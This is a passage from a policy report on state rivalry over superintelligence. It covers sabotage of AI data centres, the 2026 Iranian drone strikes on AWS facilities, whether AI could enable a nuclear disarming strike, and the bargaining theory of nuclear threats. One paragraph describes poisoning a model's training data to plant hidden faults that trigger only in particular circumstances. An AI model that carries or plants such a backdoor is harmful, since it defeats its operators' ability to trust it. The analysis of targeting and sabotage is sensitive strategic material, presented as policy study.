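How much this reply helps depends on how quickly a rival can react. Suppose a trailing state needs three months to notice a recursion, one month to confirm it and two months to decide and prepare. If the recursion takes a year, the state has six months left to act. If the recursion takes six months, the attack comes just as the leader finishes. "Months to years" could therefore leave the state ample time to act or none, and nobody has yet observed a full recursion.

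Hendrycks and Khoja also argue that poor visibility is a danger of any race to superintelligence, whether or not states adopt their proposal. This is a fair defence, but a trailing state that can't see what the leader is doing still has a weak threat, and it may be tempted to attack early as a precaution.

MIRI would move the red line to something outsiders can count, such as the production of advanced chips or their concentration in data centres. A trailing state could monitor this with much more confidence. But the United States crossed any such line long ago, and a rival that treated every large data centre as a threat would be objecting to much of the American technology industry.

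### How far sabotage set back Iran's nuclear programme

No government is known to have stopped a rival's AI programme by force, so the closest precedents are the attacks on Iran's nuclear sites. The best-known covert attack used Stuxnet, a computer worm that most experts believe the United States and Israel built. It made centrifuges at the Natanz enrichment plant run at damaging speeds while the operators saw normal readings. Around the end of 2009, Iran had to replace about 1,000 of its roughly 9,000 centrifuges. MIRI expects that an attack on AI chips would also fall well short of destroying them all, because the chips come in different types and belong to different organisations.

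American officials estimated that Stuxnet and related sabotage had delayed Iran by 18 months to two years. Other experts thought the delay was much shorter, because Iran replaced the broken machines within months and its output of enriched uranium kept rising. The attack depended on secrecy, which limited how long it could last. Once researchers discovered the worm in 2010, Iran knew what to look for.

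Bombing did more damage, and estimates of the delay it caused covered a similar range. Israel and the United States struck Natanz, Fordow and other Iranian nuclear sites in June 2025. An early American intelligence assessment put the delay at only a few months, while the Pentagon later said one to two years. The head of the International Atomic Energy Agency thought Iran could be enriching uranium again within months. Before the strikes, Iran had about 440 kilograms of uranium enriched to 60%, close to weapons grade, and at the end of 2025 inspectors still could not verify what had happened to it.

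The United States and Israel attacked Iran again at the end of February 2026. This campaign was far broader and killed the country's supreme leader, according to The Record's *Iranian drone strikes hit Amazon data centers in Gulf, disrupting cloud services*. The campaign's effects on the nuclear programme are hard to separate from those of a general war, so it is a poor guide to what limited sabotage could achieve.

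An AI programme would be easier to repair than Natanz in some ways. Iran had to build its own centrifuges under sanctions, whereas the leading AI companies buy chips from a large and growing industry. The owner of a finished model can also keep copies of it in many places, which Iran could not do with its uranium. However, Iran put its most important machines under a mountain, while AI companies have mostly built theirs in the open.

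### Iranian drones and Amazon's data centres

Iran's response to the 2026 attack gave the first evidence of what happens when a state bombs data centres. On 1 March, Iranian drones hit two Amazon Web Services facilities in the United Arab Emirates, and a nearby strike damaged a third in Bahrain. The Uptime Institute, which sets standards for data centres, considers this the first confirmed military attack on one of the giant cloud companies, according to Tom's Hardware's *Iranian drone strikes hit three AWS data centers*. The strikes damaged the buildings and cut their power, and water from the fire-fighting systems ruined more equipment.

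Amazon divides each region into *availability zones*, groups of data centres with their own power, cooling and network connections. If one zone fails, customers can carry on in the others. But the attack disabled two of the three zones in the Emirates at once, which was more than the system could handle, and one zone in Bahrain lost power. The Record reported that the attack disrupted about 60 services, including the basic ones customers use to rent computers, store files and run databases. The ride-hailing company Careem, the payment firms Hubpay and Alaan, and several of the Emirates' largest banks reported problems.

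The outage lasted much longer than the attack. In April a second zone in Bahrain failed, and the whole region went offline. The Wall Street Journal's *The Gulf’s AI Nightmare Came Courtesy of an Iranian Drone* reported in September that more than 130 services were still down in Abu Dhabi and 140 in Bahrain, and that Amazon had restored just five in each. On 15 September Amazon announced that it could not recover data stored only in Bahrain or in one of the Emirati zones (Help Net Security, *Iranian strikes on AWS facilities left customer data beyond recovery*, 2026). Reuters' *Amazon’s AWS unable to restore access at some Mideast data centers* reported that Amazon had been advising customers to leave since March, and that most did so before the second Bahrain zone failed.

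A few cheap drones put expensive buildings out of use for more than half a year, though most customers could keep working. Iran damaged the property of one of America's largest companies despite being far weaker than the United States. But those buildings were in small countries near Iran, and a data centre in Texas or Indiana would be much harder to reach.

### The threat to Stargate

Iran then threatened a site meant for AI, Stargate UAE. The Emirati company G42 is building this one-gigawatt cluster near Abu Dhabi with OpenAI and other American firms, as the first phase of a planned five-gigawatt campus. In late March Iran's Revolutionary Guard published a list of 18 companies it might attack, including G42, and in April an Iranian military video named Stargate itself. Clancy and Naugle, who value the project at $30 billion, note that Iran did not carry out this threat.

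The threat still had effects. Reuters' *UAE revises AI data center plan after Iranian attacks, sources say* (2026) reports, citing six people familiar with the matter, that the Emirates were quietly revising the plan for the campus. The National's *UAE's AI power advantage faces its biggest test yet* (2026) describes the new version as a network of smaller sites, with underground buildings, air defences and duplicate power and cooling. Each extra site needs its own grid connection, and spreading the chips out can make them less useful for large training runs, which work best when the chips are close together. The Wall Street Journal reports that OpenAI had still not signed a lease in September.

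Iran has not stopped the construction, however. An executive at a state-owned AI company said in El Colombiano's *¿Por qué ni la guerra frena el auge de la inteligencia artificial* that work on Stargate "never stopped" and that the first 200 megawatts were almost finished. The executive had an interest in saying so, but outside analysts describe the region similarly. EnterpriseAM's *Gulf champions and Western firms are staying the course on AI infrastructure* (2026) reports that work on more than $100 billion of AI projects in the Gulf has generally continued, despite some delays and a sharp rise in insurance costs.

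In October the speaker of Iran's parliament warned Gulf governments to give no money, land or energy to AI companies that aid attacks on Iran. This warning is compellence, because it requires them to give up projects they have already started. So far they have paid for protection instead. Iran has made its neighbours' AI projects more expensive without gaining anything, much as in the bargaining example where a trailing state built a threat and the leader responded by hardening its projects.

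### Would a training run have survived?

The long outage at the Amazon facilities is a poor guide to how long a similar attack would delay AI research, because those facilities served businesses in the region. A bank's app has to work every day and often has to keep its data in the country, whereas a training run has no customers waiting for it and can take place anywhere. Developers save copies of the unfinished model during training, so if they lose a data centre, they can continue from the last good copy on other computers.

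Amazon's customers could move to ordinary servers in Europe, but a developer that lost a gigawatt of AI chips might find nobody with another gigawatt to rent. AI sites are also much larger than the ones Iran hit, which makes them easier targets. The Wall Street Journal puts their cost at $50 billion or more per gigawatt.

The time the developer loses depends on how much of its computing power was at the damaged site. If a tenth of its chips were there and the site stayed closed for a year, it would lose a tenth of a year's computing, or about five weeks. If nearly all its chips were there, it could lose most of the year. The Gulf attacks show that damage to a single site can last, but a trailing state would need to hit enough sites to slow the whole programme.

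### What a larger attack could achieve

A quantitative model of missile strikes on American and Chinese AI suggests that even very large attacks would delay development by one to five years. The model combines forecasts of chip supply with estimates of how much research will speed up as AI does more of the work. No scenario produced a delay of more than three years if the attack came in the last year before superintelligence.

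Destroying data centres alone achieves little in this model, even if the attacker wipes out 90% of a country's computing power. In an example with invented numbers, a leader has 100 units of computing power, and chip factories will supply another 150 in the coming year and 375 in the year after, so its total grows two and a half times a year. An attack destroys 90 of the 100 units but leaves the factories untouched, so the leader is back to 100 after about seven months. Because the loss stays at 90 units while the factories' output grows, the delay shrinks over time. The leader reaches 250 units about three months later than planned, and 625 units about five weeks late.

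Attacks on the chip industry have longer-lasting effects because they remove future chips as well. In the model, their greatest effect is nearly ten times that of attacks on data centres. But they work best before the leader has installed the chips it needs, when there would be little proof that anyone was close to superintelligence. By the time a recursion gave the trailing state a clear reason to act, these attacks would have lost much of their value. MIRI's preference for early red lines fits this finding, though it would mean attacking on much weaker evidence.

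The leader would also adapt. In the model, the government can give nine tenths of the surviving computing power to the leading developer, which uses all of it for research. This nearly cancels out the effect of even a combined attack on data centres and chip factories, and a weaker attack could leave the leading project better off than before. Suppose that project has 20 of a country's 100 units of computing power, and an attack destroys half of the country's total. If the government then gives the project nine tenths of the remaining 50 units, it has 45, more than twice what it started with.

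Only continued attacks on each new data centre slowed the leader much more, and those attacks would amount to a long war. Even a single large attack would have to hit dozens of sites in a nuclear-armed country. China would find this harder than the United States would, because it would have more targets to hit and less ability to strike far from home. China also depends on many of the same chips, so attacking their supply would hurt its own companies.

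The model may overstate the leader's resilience. It assumes that the leader keeps developing AI at full speed and that someone keeps paying for new data centres, although private investors might refuse to fund buildings that a foreign power was bombing. It also assumes that AI makes research much faster, so that better software quickly makes up for missing chips. Without that speed-up, lost hardware would matter more, but the leader would also be less likely to become dominant.

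The effect of covert sabotage is even harder to estimate. MIRI reports that in tabletop exercises, where people act out a crisis, the American and Chinese teams often sabotaged each other's AI projects in secret. Both sides slowed down, but neither stopped. MIRI admits that the sample is small, and the results depended on what the organisers thought sabotage could do.

### Whose hackers gain most from AI?

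Better AI could help a trailing state break into the leader's systems, but it could also help the leader find the weaknesses first. At present the leader has the advantage, since Kimi K3 did far worse than the strongest models in the British and American tests.

This lead protects the leader only if the leader uses the time to make repairs. Suppose its AI can find a weakness six months before a rival's AI can. If engineers fix the weakness within three months, it is gone before the rival can find it. If they need a year, the rival has six months to exploit it. Companies can update most software in days, but the equipment that controls power and cooling often stays in service for many years, and its owners are reluctant to switch it off. The leader's data centres could therefore stay exposed to a rival whose AI was clearly worse.

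A trailing state doesn't have to rely on its own AI either. It has human hackers, and it may be able to recruit people who work for the developer or corrupt a model's training data. Help Net Security cites research in which the number of poisoned samples needed stayed nearly constant however large the training data was, so this kind of sabotage takes little effort even against a large dataset. But that research concerned hidden faults that appear only in particular circumstances. Such a fault might make the leading state afraid to trust its model without making the model any less capable.

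Each successful break-in also gives the leader a reason to repair the weakness, cut its most important computers off from the internet and screen its staff. As the leader's AI takes over more of this work, the repairs should come faster. AI probably helps the saboteur most while the leader's systems still have many old, unfixed weaknesses, and helps the leader more after that.

### How long a delay would be enough?

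Delaying American AI by a year might narrow China's lag without closing it, even though that lag is now less than a year. China has far less computing power and relies partly on distilling American models. If those models stopped improving, China would soon have to make progress without new ones to copy. It would also have to avoid similar damage to its own data centres.

Russia has no frontier developer and could not catch up even in five years. A delay is useful to such a state only as time to negotiate or to prepare its defences before the leader succeeds.

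The leader would compare what it would lose from the delay with what it would give up in a settlement. If the leader lost only 10 units from a year's delay in the earlier example, the trailing state would gain just 2.5 by threatening that delay. The delay would be worth far more to the trailing state if it could repeat the attack each time the leader recovered, but the leader would also learn from each attack what it needed to protect.

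## Would a nuclear deterrent survive an opponent far ahead in AI?

If a trailing state can't stop the leader by sabotage, its nuclear weapons still protect it as long as enough of them would survive an attack. A *disarming strike* is an attack meant to destroy a country's nuclear weapons before it can use them. Winter-Levy and Nikita Lalwani, a former White House technology official, told 80,000 Hours that AI will probably not make such a strike practical. Pimpale, a research fellow at the Foundation for American Innovation, argued in June 2026 that a large enough AI lead could make one practical by the mid-2030s.

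### What a disarming strike must achieve

The attacker has to find and destroy nearly all of the weapons at about the same time, stop the survivors from receiving or acting on an order to fire, and shoot down whatever the victim still launches. Kristensen and Korda estimate that the nuclear powers had these forces in January 2026:

| State | Warheads in military stockpile | Main forces |
|---|---|---|
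| Russia | 4,400 | 324 silo and mobile long-range missiles, 13 submarines, 60 bombers, and shorter-range weapons in storage |
| United States | 3,700 | 400 silo missiles, 14 submarines, 65 bombers |
| China | 620 | About 340 silos, 130 mobile long-range launchers, six submarines, and shorter-range missiles |
| France | 290 | Four submarines, 50 aircraft |
| United Kingdom | 225 | Four submarines, one of them at sea at any time |
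| India | 190 | Aircraft, land-based missiles, three submarines |
| Pakistan | 170 | Aircraft and land-based missiles |
| Israel | 90 | Aircraft, land-based missiles, probably submarines |
| North Korea | 60 | Land-based missiles |

A simple calculation shows how thorough the attacker would have to be. Russia has about 1,800 warheads on missiles or at bomber bases. China keeps most of its 620 in storage, but suppose it had made them all ready, and that North Korea had done the same with its 60. On average, these numbers would get through:

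| Destroyed by the strike | Intercepted afterwards | Russia | China | North Korea |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 90% | None | 180 | 62 | 6 |
| 90% | 90% | 18 | 6.2 | 0.6 |
| 99% | 90% | 1.8 | 0.62 | 0.06 |
| 99.9% | 90% | 0.18 | 0.06 | 0.006 |

Destroying 90% of China's arsenal would be a major military success, but it would still leave 62 warheads. Even in the third row, the chance that at least one warhead arrives is 46% for China, 83% for Russia and 6% for North Korea. These figures assume that each warhead has the same small chance of arriving, independently of the others.

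Failures in a real attack would come in clusters. The British submarine on patrol carries about 40 warheads, so an attacker with a 99% chance of sinking it has a 1% chance of facing all 40 and otherwise faces none. A decoy that fools one sensor may also fool every other sensor of the same type.

### Submarines

Submarines are hard to find because the ocean is vast and seawater blocks radar. Sound travels further underwater, but the sea is noisy, and modern submarines are so quiet that they have sometimes collided with each other.

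AI could help find submarines by combining faint clues that mean little separately, such as sonar recordings, the slight magnetic disturbance from a steel hull and the wake a submerged submarine leaves on the surface. Pimpale expects a state leading in AI to look for these wakes with a large constellation of radar satellites, which work at night and through cloud. Other satellites could use laser pulses to detect submarines within 200 metres of the surface, even stationary ones, though only in clear weather. Underwater drones would have to follow each submarine, because the satellites would reveal its position only now and then.

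A submarine sighting soon loses its value without constant tracking. After one hour, a submarine moving at 20 kilometres an hour could be anywhere within about 1,260 square kilometres. If one warhead could sink it from 5 kilometres away, the attacker would need at least 16 warheads to cover that area, and at least 144 after three hours. *Superintelligence vs. The Second Strike*, a post on the forum LessWrong, notes that this requirement would limit China more than the United States, because China has so few warheads.

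Winter-Levy doubts that drones could keep up such a watch. Most have little endurance and can't communicate secretly over long distances. Russian and Chinese submarines also tend to stay near home, where their own navies can protect them and remove foreign sensors. The weaker side can play recordings of a submarine through underwater speakers, and the Modern War Institute at West Point suggests that AI-controlled drones could also imitate its movements.

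A navy can still be slow to protect itself. From the 1960s to the 1980s, the United States was good at tracking Soviet submarines, which were noisy and had to pass through narrow waters between Greenland, Iceland and Britain. Pimpale writes in *Can AI Enable Nuclear Counterforce Strike?* that the Americans could follow almost all of them. Winter-Levy thinks the United States never came close to being able to disarm the Soviet Union. On either account, the Soviet submarines were for years more exposed than their commanders would have wanted.

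The attacker may also need to find only a few submarines. Most countries keep only a fraction of their fleet at sea in peacetime, and the rest sit in known ports, where an ordinary missile could destroy them.

### Mobile missiles and silos

Russia and China also carry long-range missiles on large trucks. In a crisis these can leave their bases, hide in tunnels or under bridges, and move at night. AI is well suited to finding them because the United States already collects more satellite images and intercepted signals than its analysts can examine, and AI can be trained on pictures of the launchers China parades through Beijing. Narrowing the search area would also reduce the number of warheads needed to destroy the launchers inside it.

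The cheapest defences require no advanced AI. A country can cover stretches of road with netting, build dummy launchers or drive the real ones faster. In a war it could also shoot down satellites to open gaps in the coverage. Pimpale accepts that tunnels and decoys are fairly quick to build, but stresses that Russia and China normally keep their launchers at known bases. An attacker who struck without warning would have little need to search for them.

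Silos never move, but an attacker needs almost a direct hit to destroy one and may not know which are loaded. Kristensen and Korda estimate that China has 320 silos for one type of missile but only about 150 warheads for them. If the United States aimed two warheads at each silo, it would use 640, more than a third of those it has deployed, to destroy at most about 150 Chinese ones.

Better guidance would make silos easier to destroy, and might also make governments more willing to consider an attack. Pimpale cites research suggesting that warheads accurate to within metres could be small enough to produce little fallout, reducing expected deaths from millions to tens of thousands. That estimate assumes the strike works and nobody retaliates.

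The main way to save a missile in a silo is to fire it before the enemy's warhead arrives. A missile from a nearby submarine could cover 2,000 kilometres in about 10 minutes, but Pimpale thinks leaders would need at least 15 minutes to assess an attack and order a response. American officials believe that China's satellites can detect the launch of a long-range missile within 90 seconds and alert a command centre within three to four minutes. Even if the warning came as quickly for a submarine's missile, China's leaders would have only six or seven minutes left to decide.

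### Blocking the order to fire

A state ahead in AI might prevent retaliation without finding every missile, by cutting the links between its opponent's government and nuclear forces. AI could help it track airborne command posts, blind early-warning satellites or break into the networks that carry orders. Winter-Levy considers hacking the most plausible of these routes and the hardest to assess, because outsiders know little about the networks and AI will help defenders too.

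An attacker would know little about its opponent's nuclear command systems. It couldn't test its malware on the real system without risking discovery, and a government that found an intruder in its nuclear network might think an attack had begun. The attacker could rehearse on a copy, but the copy would be only as accurate as its knowledge of the original. Some command bunkers are 700 metres underground, deep enough to survive a direct nuclear hit.

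Losing contact with the capital might not prevent retaliation either. British submarines carry a sealed letter from the prime minister, which the commander opens after concluding that an attack has destroyed the country. Russia reportedly still has Perimeter, a Soviet system meant to bypass the normal chain of command if a strike cuts off the leadership.

Pimpale also thinks hackers probably couldn't disable a warning system outright, but they might confuse it or make its operators doubt what they saw. That could delay a response by several minutes, which would help only an attacker that could already destroy most of the weapons in that time.

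### Missile defence

Pimpale's case depends most on missile defence, since a good defence could stop the missiles that a first strike missed. Today's defences are far from good enough. The United States has 44 interceptors against long-range missiles, and he gives each a 55% chance of a hit. If it fired four at each warhead, it would stop about 96% of the warheads it fired at, but it would run out of interceptors after 11 warheads.

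A missile defence has less than 30 minutes to track objects moving at 20 times the speed of sound and pick out the warheads from the decoys. AI could help with both tasks, but it would need reliable data on enemy decoys, and the enemy could falsify its missile tests to mislead the software. Winter-Levy estimates that a system that might stop North Korea's long-range missiles would cost about $3.5 trillion over 20 years, and doubts that it could stop Russia's.

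Pimpale proposes putting about 100,000 interceptors in orbit. He argues that AI would make this affordable by doing most of the design, testing and office work. If a missile costs $1 million and an interceptor costs $10 million, the attacker can always afford to build more missiles than the defender can stop, but cutting the interceptor's cost to $100,000 moves the advantage to the defender.

That example needs a hundredfold fall in price, but the same article predicts that AI could cut the cost of military hardware about tenfold, which would only make the interceptor as expensive as the missile. Even a tenfold cut looks difficult. Pimpale's own figures for two rocket companies put research and administration at between half and two thirds of spending, so if AI did all of this work for free, costs would fall by a factor of two or three. To reach a tenfold cut, production would also have to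 become three to five times cheaper. This is possible, since some satellite parts sell for over $100,000 but contain only a few thousand dollars' worth of components. However, it would depend on factories and suppliers as well as on AI.

A trailing state could also avoid the interceptors. In November 2025 Russia launched a submarine to carry Poseidon, a nuclear-armed torpedo with its own reactor that can supposedly travel thousands of miles. A country could instead smuggle a bomb into a port. These weapons are slow or risky to use, but missile defences would not stop them.

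### Where the two assessments part

Pimpale and Winter-Levy mostly agree on what makes a disarming strike difficult, but disagree on whether the leading state could overcome those difficulties faster than its rival could add new ones.

Winter-Levy and Lalwani expect the weaker side to keep up because its measures are often simple and most of the leader's preparations would be visible. Pimpale expects the leader to counter each new measure faster and more cheaply. He estimates that once the leader's AI lead was large enough, it would take two to five years to build what it needed.

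On that estimate, a six-month lead would not be enough, because the rival would have similar AI long before the leader finished building and could use it to hide its forces. Pimpale's argument therefore requires a lead of several years, or one that keeps growing because the leader's AI speeds up its own development. China is less exposed than a country without advanced AI. Pimpale expects Russia's forces to rely on freely available models several years behind the frontier, but Russia has about seven times as many warheads as China. North Korea has neither a large arsenal nor missile submarines in service, so its deterrent would probably fail first.

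Pimpale considers a peacetime strike, when most submarines are in port and mobile missiles are at their bases, while Winter-Levy and Lalwani mostly consider a crisis in which the victim has already dispersed its forces. A trailing state can reduce the danger of a surprise attack by keeping more weapons on patrol, but this costs money and wears out crews. British submarine patrols lasted 60 to 70 days in the 1970s, but recent ones have lasted 150 to 200, according to Kristensen and Korda, who link the longer patrols to accidents and personnel problems.

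Winter-Levy and Lalwani are much less confident that a nuclear deterrent would survive if AI improves from below human level to far above it within months, because the leader might then locate its rival's forces before the rival could respond.

### How sure would a leader have to be?

Lalwani asks us to imagine telling a president that an AI system has located all of China's nuclear weapons with complete certainty. The president would have to believe it, and then order hundreds of nuclear explosions based on a plan nobody had been able to test.

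In the bargaining example, a leader would have 95 units if it left its rival alone and 100 if it disarmed the rival and took everything. If it would lose 60 units to retaliation, the strike is worthwhile only if the chance of retaliation is below about 8%. The risk of retaliation from China was 46% even when the strike destroyed 99% of its warheads and defences stopped most of the rest.

But suppose the rival had used its threats to win 30 units, leaving the leader with 70. Disarming it would now gain the leader 30 units instead of 5, so a strike would be worthwhile at any risk below 50%. A trailing state that demands a lot therefore needs a more secure arsenal than one that only wants to be left alone. These figures leave out the value of human lives, and counting it would make most governments far more cautious.

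Strategists disagree about whether a strike is useful if it isn't almost certain to prevent retaliation. By Waltz and Jervis's reasoning, a strike that lets 10% of Russia's warheads through is pointless. American policy has long reflected another view, *damage limitation*, which holds that losing two cities is very different from losing 20. A state leading in AI that could reduce its losses this much might still not want a nuclear war, but its threats to risk one would be easier to believe.

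A state far ahead in AI might get what it wanted without attacking. Pimpale suggests that it could show its capabilities openly, in the hope that a rival with no prospect of retaliating would give in. A commenter on *Superintelligence vs the Second Strike* worries less about a deliberate strike than about leaders seizing resources or bargaining more recklessly because they feel safer. The trailing state's arsenal would lose some of its bargaining value as soon as both sides doubted it could survive an attack, even if most of the missiles would have survived.

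### What a state that fears disarmament might do

A small chance of retaliation may deter the state ahead in AI, while its rival worries about a small chance of being disarmed. SIPRI's *Pragmatic approaches to governance at the AI nuclear nexus* (2025) warns that fear of falling behind in AI could push a nuclear power towards *launch on warning*, firing when sensors report an attack but before any warhead has landed. This would protect its silo-based missiles, but a false alarm could start a nuclear war.

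Beliefs about AI may be enough to make a country accept more nuclear risk. Michael Horowitz's *Artificial Intelligence and the Future of Strategic Stability* argues that the nuclear risks a country accepts depend on what it believes about technological progress as well as on the progress itself. China seems to be moving towards launch on warning, although in November 2025 it repeated its promise never to use nuclear weapons first. AI may not be the reason, since American missiles and missile defences would be enough to worry China.

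The *Introduction* to a roundtable on emerging technologies suggests that such a state might also use nuclear weapons earlier in a war or plan to strike first. It could delegate or automate the decision to fire, as Goldstein and Salib warned. North Korea announced in 2022 that it would launch "automatically and immediately" if an attack endangered its command system. Several governments have promised to keep humans in control of nuclear decisions, but the Arms Control Association's *AI and the Nuclear Balance of Terror* notes that they have never agreed on what this means.

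Minor incidents can cause false alarms of nuclear war. During the Cuban Missile Crisis in 1962, a bear at the fence of an American base in Minnesota set off alerts across the region. At an airfield in Wisconsin, the wrong alarm sounded, signalling that war had begun. An officer realised the mistake before the crews took off in their nuclear-armed interceptor aircraft. If people had only a few minutes to decide, or if a machine made the decision, there might be no time for anyone to catch such a mistake.

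The leader would share this danger, so it might make concessions to reduce it. For instance, it could limit its radar satellites and interceptors if its rival agreed not to launch on warning. Pimpale doubts that a leader would sign such a treaty, because he thinks only the trailing state would gain, but the leader could gain too. Suppose launch on warning added half a percentage point a year to the chance of an accidental nuclear attack on the leader. Over 20 years the risk would be nearly 10%, and with 60 units at stake, avoiding it would be worth almost 6 units to the leader, more than the 5 it could gain by disarming its rival.

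## Would a losing state carry out a threat that ruins it too?

Missiles that would survive a first strike help a trailing state in bargaining only if the leader thinks that state might fire them. Once the leader has won, firing them would no longer save the trailing state from domination. Suppose the trailing state demands 30 of the 100 units in the earlier example, and the leader will give only 12.5. If the trailing state responds with a nuclear attack, it loses the 12.5 units and probably its cities, and it doesn't get the other 17.5.

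In *The Theory and Practice of Blackmail* (1968), Daniel Ellsberg, an American strategist at RAND, noted that most threats are hard to believe because carrying them out would be costly or irrational. He listed four ways to make such a threat plausible. The threatener can commit itself irrevocably, stake something it would lose by backing down, leave the victim unsure what would be rational, or seem irrational, which is easiest if it really is.

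A losing state would find some ways of making its threat credible easier than others. Its government could stake its reputation on a demand, but saving that reputation would not be worth losing the country. It could behave irrationally, but this would also give the leading state a reason to disarm it. Strategists have written most about the two remaining methods, uncertainty and binding commitments.

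### Leaving the decision to chance

If one person in a rowboat tells another to row or he will drown them both, the other won't believe him. He is much more convincing if he starts rocking the boat so that it might tip over by accident. Schelling (1980) used this example in *The Strategy of Conflict* to explain what he called a threat that leaves something to chance. The person rocking the boat only has to accept some risk that both of them will drown, rather than be willing to drown.

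States create such risks when they put their forces on alert, move nuclear weapons closer to the enemy or start a small war. Each step makes a false alarm, a panic or a misread order more likely, whatever the two governments intend. Schelling stressed that a government can raise the risk only by doing something that leaves everyone a little less sure events are under control, not merely by announcing a risk.

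The right amount of risk depends on whether the threat is meant to deter or to compel. A deterrent threat does nothing until the other side acts, so a state can safely threaten certain disaster. A compellent threat often has to start at once and continue until the other side complies, and no state would start a disaster it knew was certain. Schelling imagined a box containing a roulette wheel that spins once a day and starts a total war if the wrong number comes up. The owner can't stop it until the other side has met the demand. If the box carries a 1% risk each week, the chance of war is about 10% after ten weeks and 41% after a year.

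The demand must therefore be something the leader can grant quickly, such as halting a training run, which it could do within days. Paying out a tenth of the income from its automated factories would take decades. The trailing state would have to end the danger when the leader signed, and then trust the leader to keep paying.

One of Schelling's examples resembles the position of a losing state. A European country with a few nuclear weapons wants Soviet troops out of Hungary. The Soviet Union ignores its threat of terrible damage, because carrying out the threat would be suicide for the European country. The country then sends one missile a day over Soviet territory, each carrying a nuclear weapon and a random device that may set it off. This shows that the country is willing to take risks. The tactic would work less well against a leading state with good missile defences, and it might provoke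 the disarming strike that the trailing state fears.

In the 1980s the political scientist Robert Powell modeled this kind of brinkmanship as a mathematical game. Two states take turns either giving in or pushing on, which raises the chance of disaster. If each knew exactly how much risk the other would accept, the less determined state would give in at once, so crises happen because neither is sure. The more determined state doesn't always win, since it may overestimate its opponent's determination and give in first.

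The political scientists Reid Pauly and Rose McDermott argue that emotions, like machines and accidents, can bring chance into a crisis. On their account, somebody still has to choose to use a nuclear weapon, but leaders under great strain may not choose as a cost-benefit calculation predicts. A government that had just lost an AI race might be so angry or humiliated that the winner would fear it could carry out its threat, even if it had nothing to gain by doing so.

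An AI race may also create a shared risk that nobody planned. In *The AI panic needs some nuclear metaphors*, Kluth compares the race to another of Schelling's images, two enemies holding matches in a room full of gasoline. If careless AI development could end in disaster for everyone, a trailing state could alarm the leader just by continuing to develop AI with few safeguards. But it would have to be close enough to the frontier for its carelessness to be dangerous.

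### How much risk would each side run?

The Danish economist Frederik Zeuthen worked out in 1930 how large a risk of breakdown a bargainer should accept, and Ellsberg later applied the same reasoning to threats. A side's *critical risk* is the highest chance of disaster at which it would still rather hold out than accept the other side's terms. It equals how much better the side's own terms are for it than the other side's terms, divided by how much better its own terms are than disaster.

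Suppose the leader offers the trailing state 12.5 out of 100, the trailing state demands 30, and a nuclear war would leave both with nothing. The leader can have 70 for certain by giving in, or hold out and get either 87.5 or nothing. It should hold out if the chance of war is below 17.5 / 87.5, or 20%. The trailing state can have 12.5 for certain by accepting the offer, or hold out and get either 30 or nothing, so it should hold out if the chance of war is below 17.5 / 30, or about 58%.

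A threat can work if the risk it creates lies between these two numbers. At 30%, for example, the leader would rather give in, while the trailing state would rather run the risk than settle for 12.5. Zeuthen assumed that the side with the lower critical risk makes the next concession. If both sides kept following this rule, they would end up with 50 each, which is also Nash's solution when a breakdown leaves both with nothing.

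The numbers change a great deal with the leader's offer and the cost of a war:

| Situation | Leader's critical risk | Trailing state's critical risk |
|---|---|---|
| The leader offers 12.5, and war leaves both with 0 | 20% | 58% |
| The leader offers 25, and war leaves both with 0 | 7% | 17% |
| The leader offers 12.5, and war would still leave it with 40 | 37% | 58% |
| The leader offers 12.5, and war is worth −500 to both | 3.0% | 3.3% |

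A leader that offers 25 units is harder to threaten because its rival has only 5 more to win. The trailing state would now accept at most a 17% risk of war, so it would no longer start a crisis that carried a 30% risk. The leader also has less reason to hold out, and a 10% risk would be enough to make it concede the last 5 units. But a threat would work only if the danger stayed between 7% and 17%. Governments can't control a nuclear crisis that finely, and few would try for so small a gain. By giving up 12.5 units in advance, the leader removes most of the reason to threaten it and still keeps 5 more than if it had met the full demand.

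The trailing state's advantage, 58% to 20%, nearly disappears if the calculation includes the value of human lives. If both governments value those lives at 500 units, the two critical risks are almost the same, and neither government would accept more than about a 3% chance of war. A poor state might run greater risks than a rich one over money, but its citizens have as much to lose in a nuclear war as the leading state's citizens do. The advantage would remain only if the trailing government cared little about its citizens, or expected to be overthrown and killed anyway.

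### Machines that remove the choice

The Soviet system Perimeter, which entered service in 1985, is the best-known attempt to make retaliation certain. Soviet leaders could switch it on in a crisis. If its sensors then detected nuclear explosions on Soviet soil and it lost contact with the military command, officers in a deep bunker gained the authority to launch rockets without further orders. These rockets would fly across the country and transmit firing orders to the remaining missiles. According to most accounts, the Soviet Union considered a fully automatic version but left the launch decision to the officers.

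Perimeter addresses the problem of a government that is destroyed before it can retaliate, or whose successors see no point in doing so. But the Soviet Union kept it secret, so it couldn't deter an enemy that didn't know it existed. Secrecy made more sense if the aim was to calm Soviet leaders. If they knew their missiles would launch even after they were killed, they could wait when radar showed an attack that might not be real.

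A device like this protects a state's territory because the nuclear explosions that would trigger it are hard to mistake for anything else. Using it to claim a share of the leader's gains would be much harder. The machine would need to detect when the leader had refused to share, or had shared slightly too little, and start a war over it. The leader would also have to believe that nobody could switch it off, and could check this only by inspecting its rival's most secret equipment. No state is known to have built one for this purpose.

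### What happened when nuclear states made demands

Past threats should show whether having nuclear weapons is enough to make demands succeed. In *Standoffs*, Sechser and Fuhrmann (2017) examined 210 cases between 1918 and 2001 in which one or more states demanded a change from another and threatened force. These cases contain 242 challenger-target pairs, and the challenger had nuclear weapons in 49 of them. Sechser and Fuhrmann counted a threat as successful only if the target met every demand and the challenger used no force.

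Challengers with nuclear weapons succeeded 20% of the time, and those without them 32%. When only the challenger had nuclear weapons, the rate was 16%. After adjusting for other differences, such as conventional strength and the stakes, Sechser and Fuhrmann estimated success rates of 29% for nuclear states and 41% for the rest. That difference could be due to chance, so the finding is that nuclear weapons didn't help challengers, not that they hurt them. This finding rests on only ten successes by nuclear states.

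The failures include several demands that the target could easily have met. American threats did not free the crew of the spy ship *Pueblo* from North Korea in 1968 or the hostages in Iran in 1979. Britain's nuclear weapons did not persuade Argentina to leave the Falkland Islands in 1982. Sechser and Fuhrmann explain that nuclear weapons are poor tools for taking things, and that a state making demands is rarely in enough danger to justify using them. They also found little sign of brinkmanship. Nuclear states made shows of force in 78% of their cases and other states in 74%, which suggests that nuclear states mostly chose not to raise the risk of war.

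The political scientist Matthew Kroenig came to a different conclusion. In 52 observations of crises between nuclear powers, he found that the state with more nuclear weapons was more likely to win. He argues that a larger arsenal lets a state run a greater risk because it reduces the damage the state expects from a nuclear war, for instance by destroying more of the enemy's missiles. The third row of the table above shows this effect, with the leader's critical risk rising from 20% to 37% if a war would still leave it with 40 units. Higgins's *Survivability not Superiority* describes the sample as 26 disputes between pairs of states, which would mean that the 52 observations count each dispute twice, once from each side.

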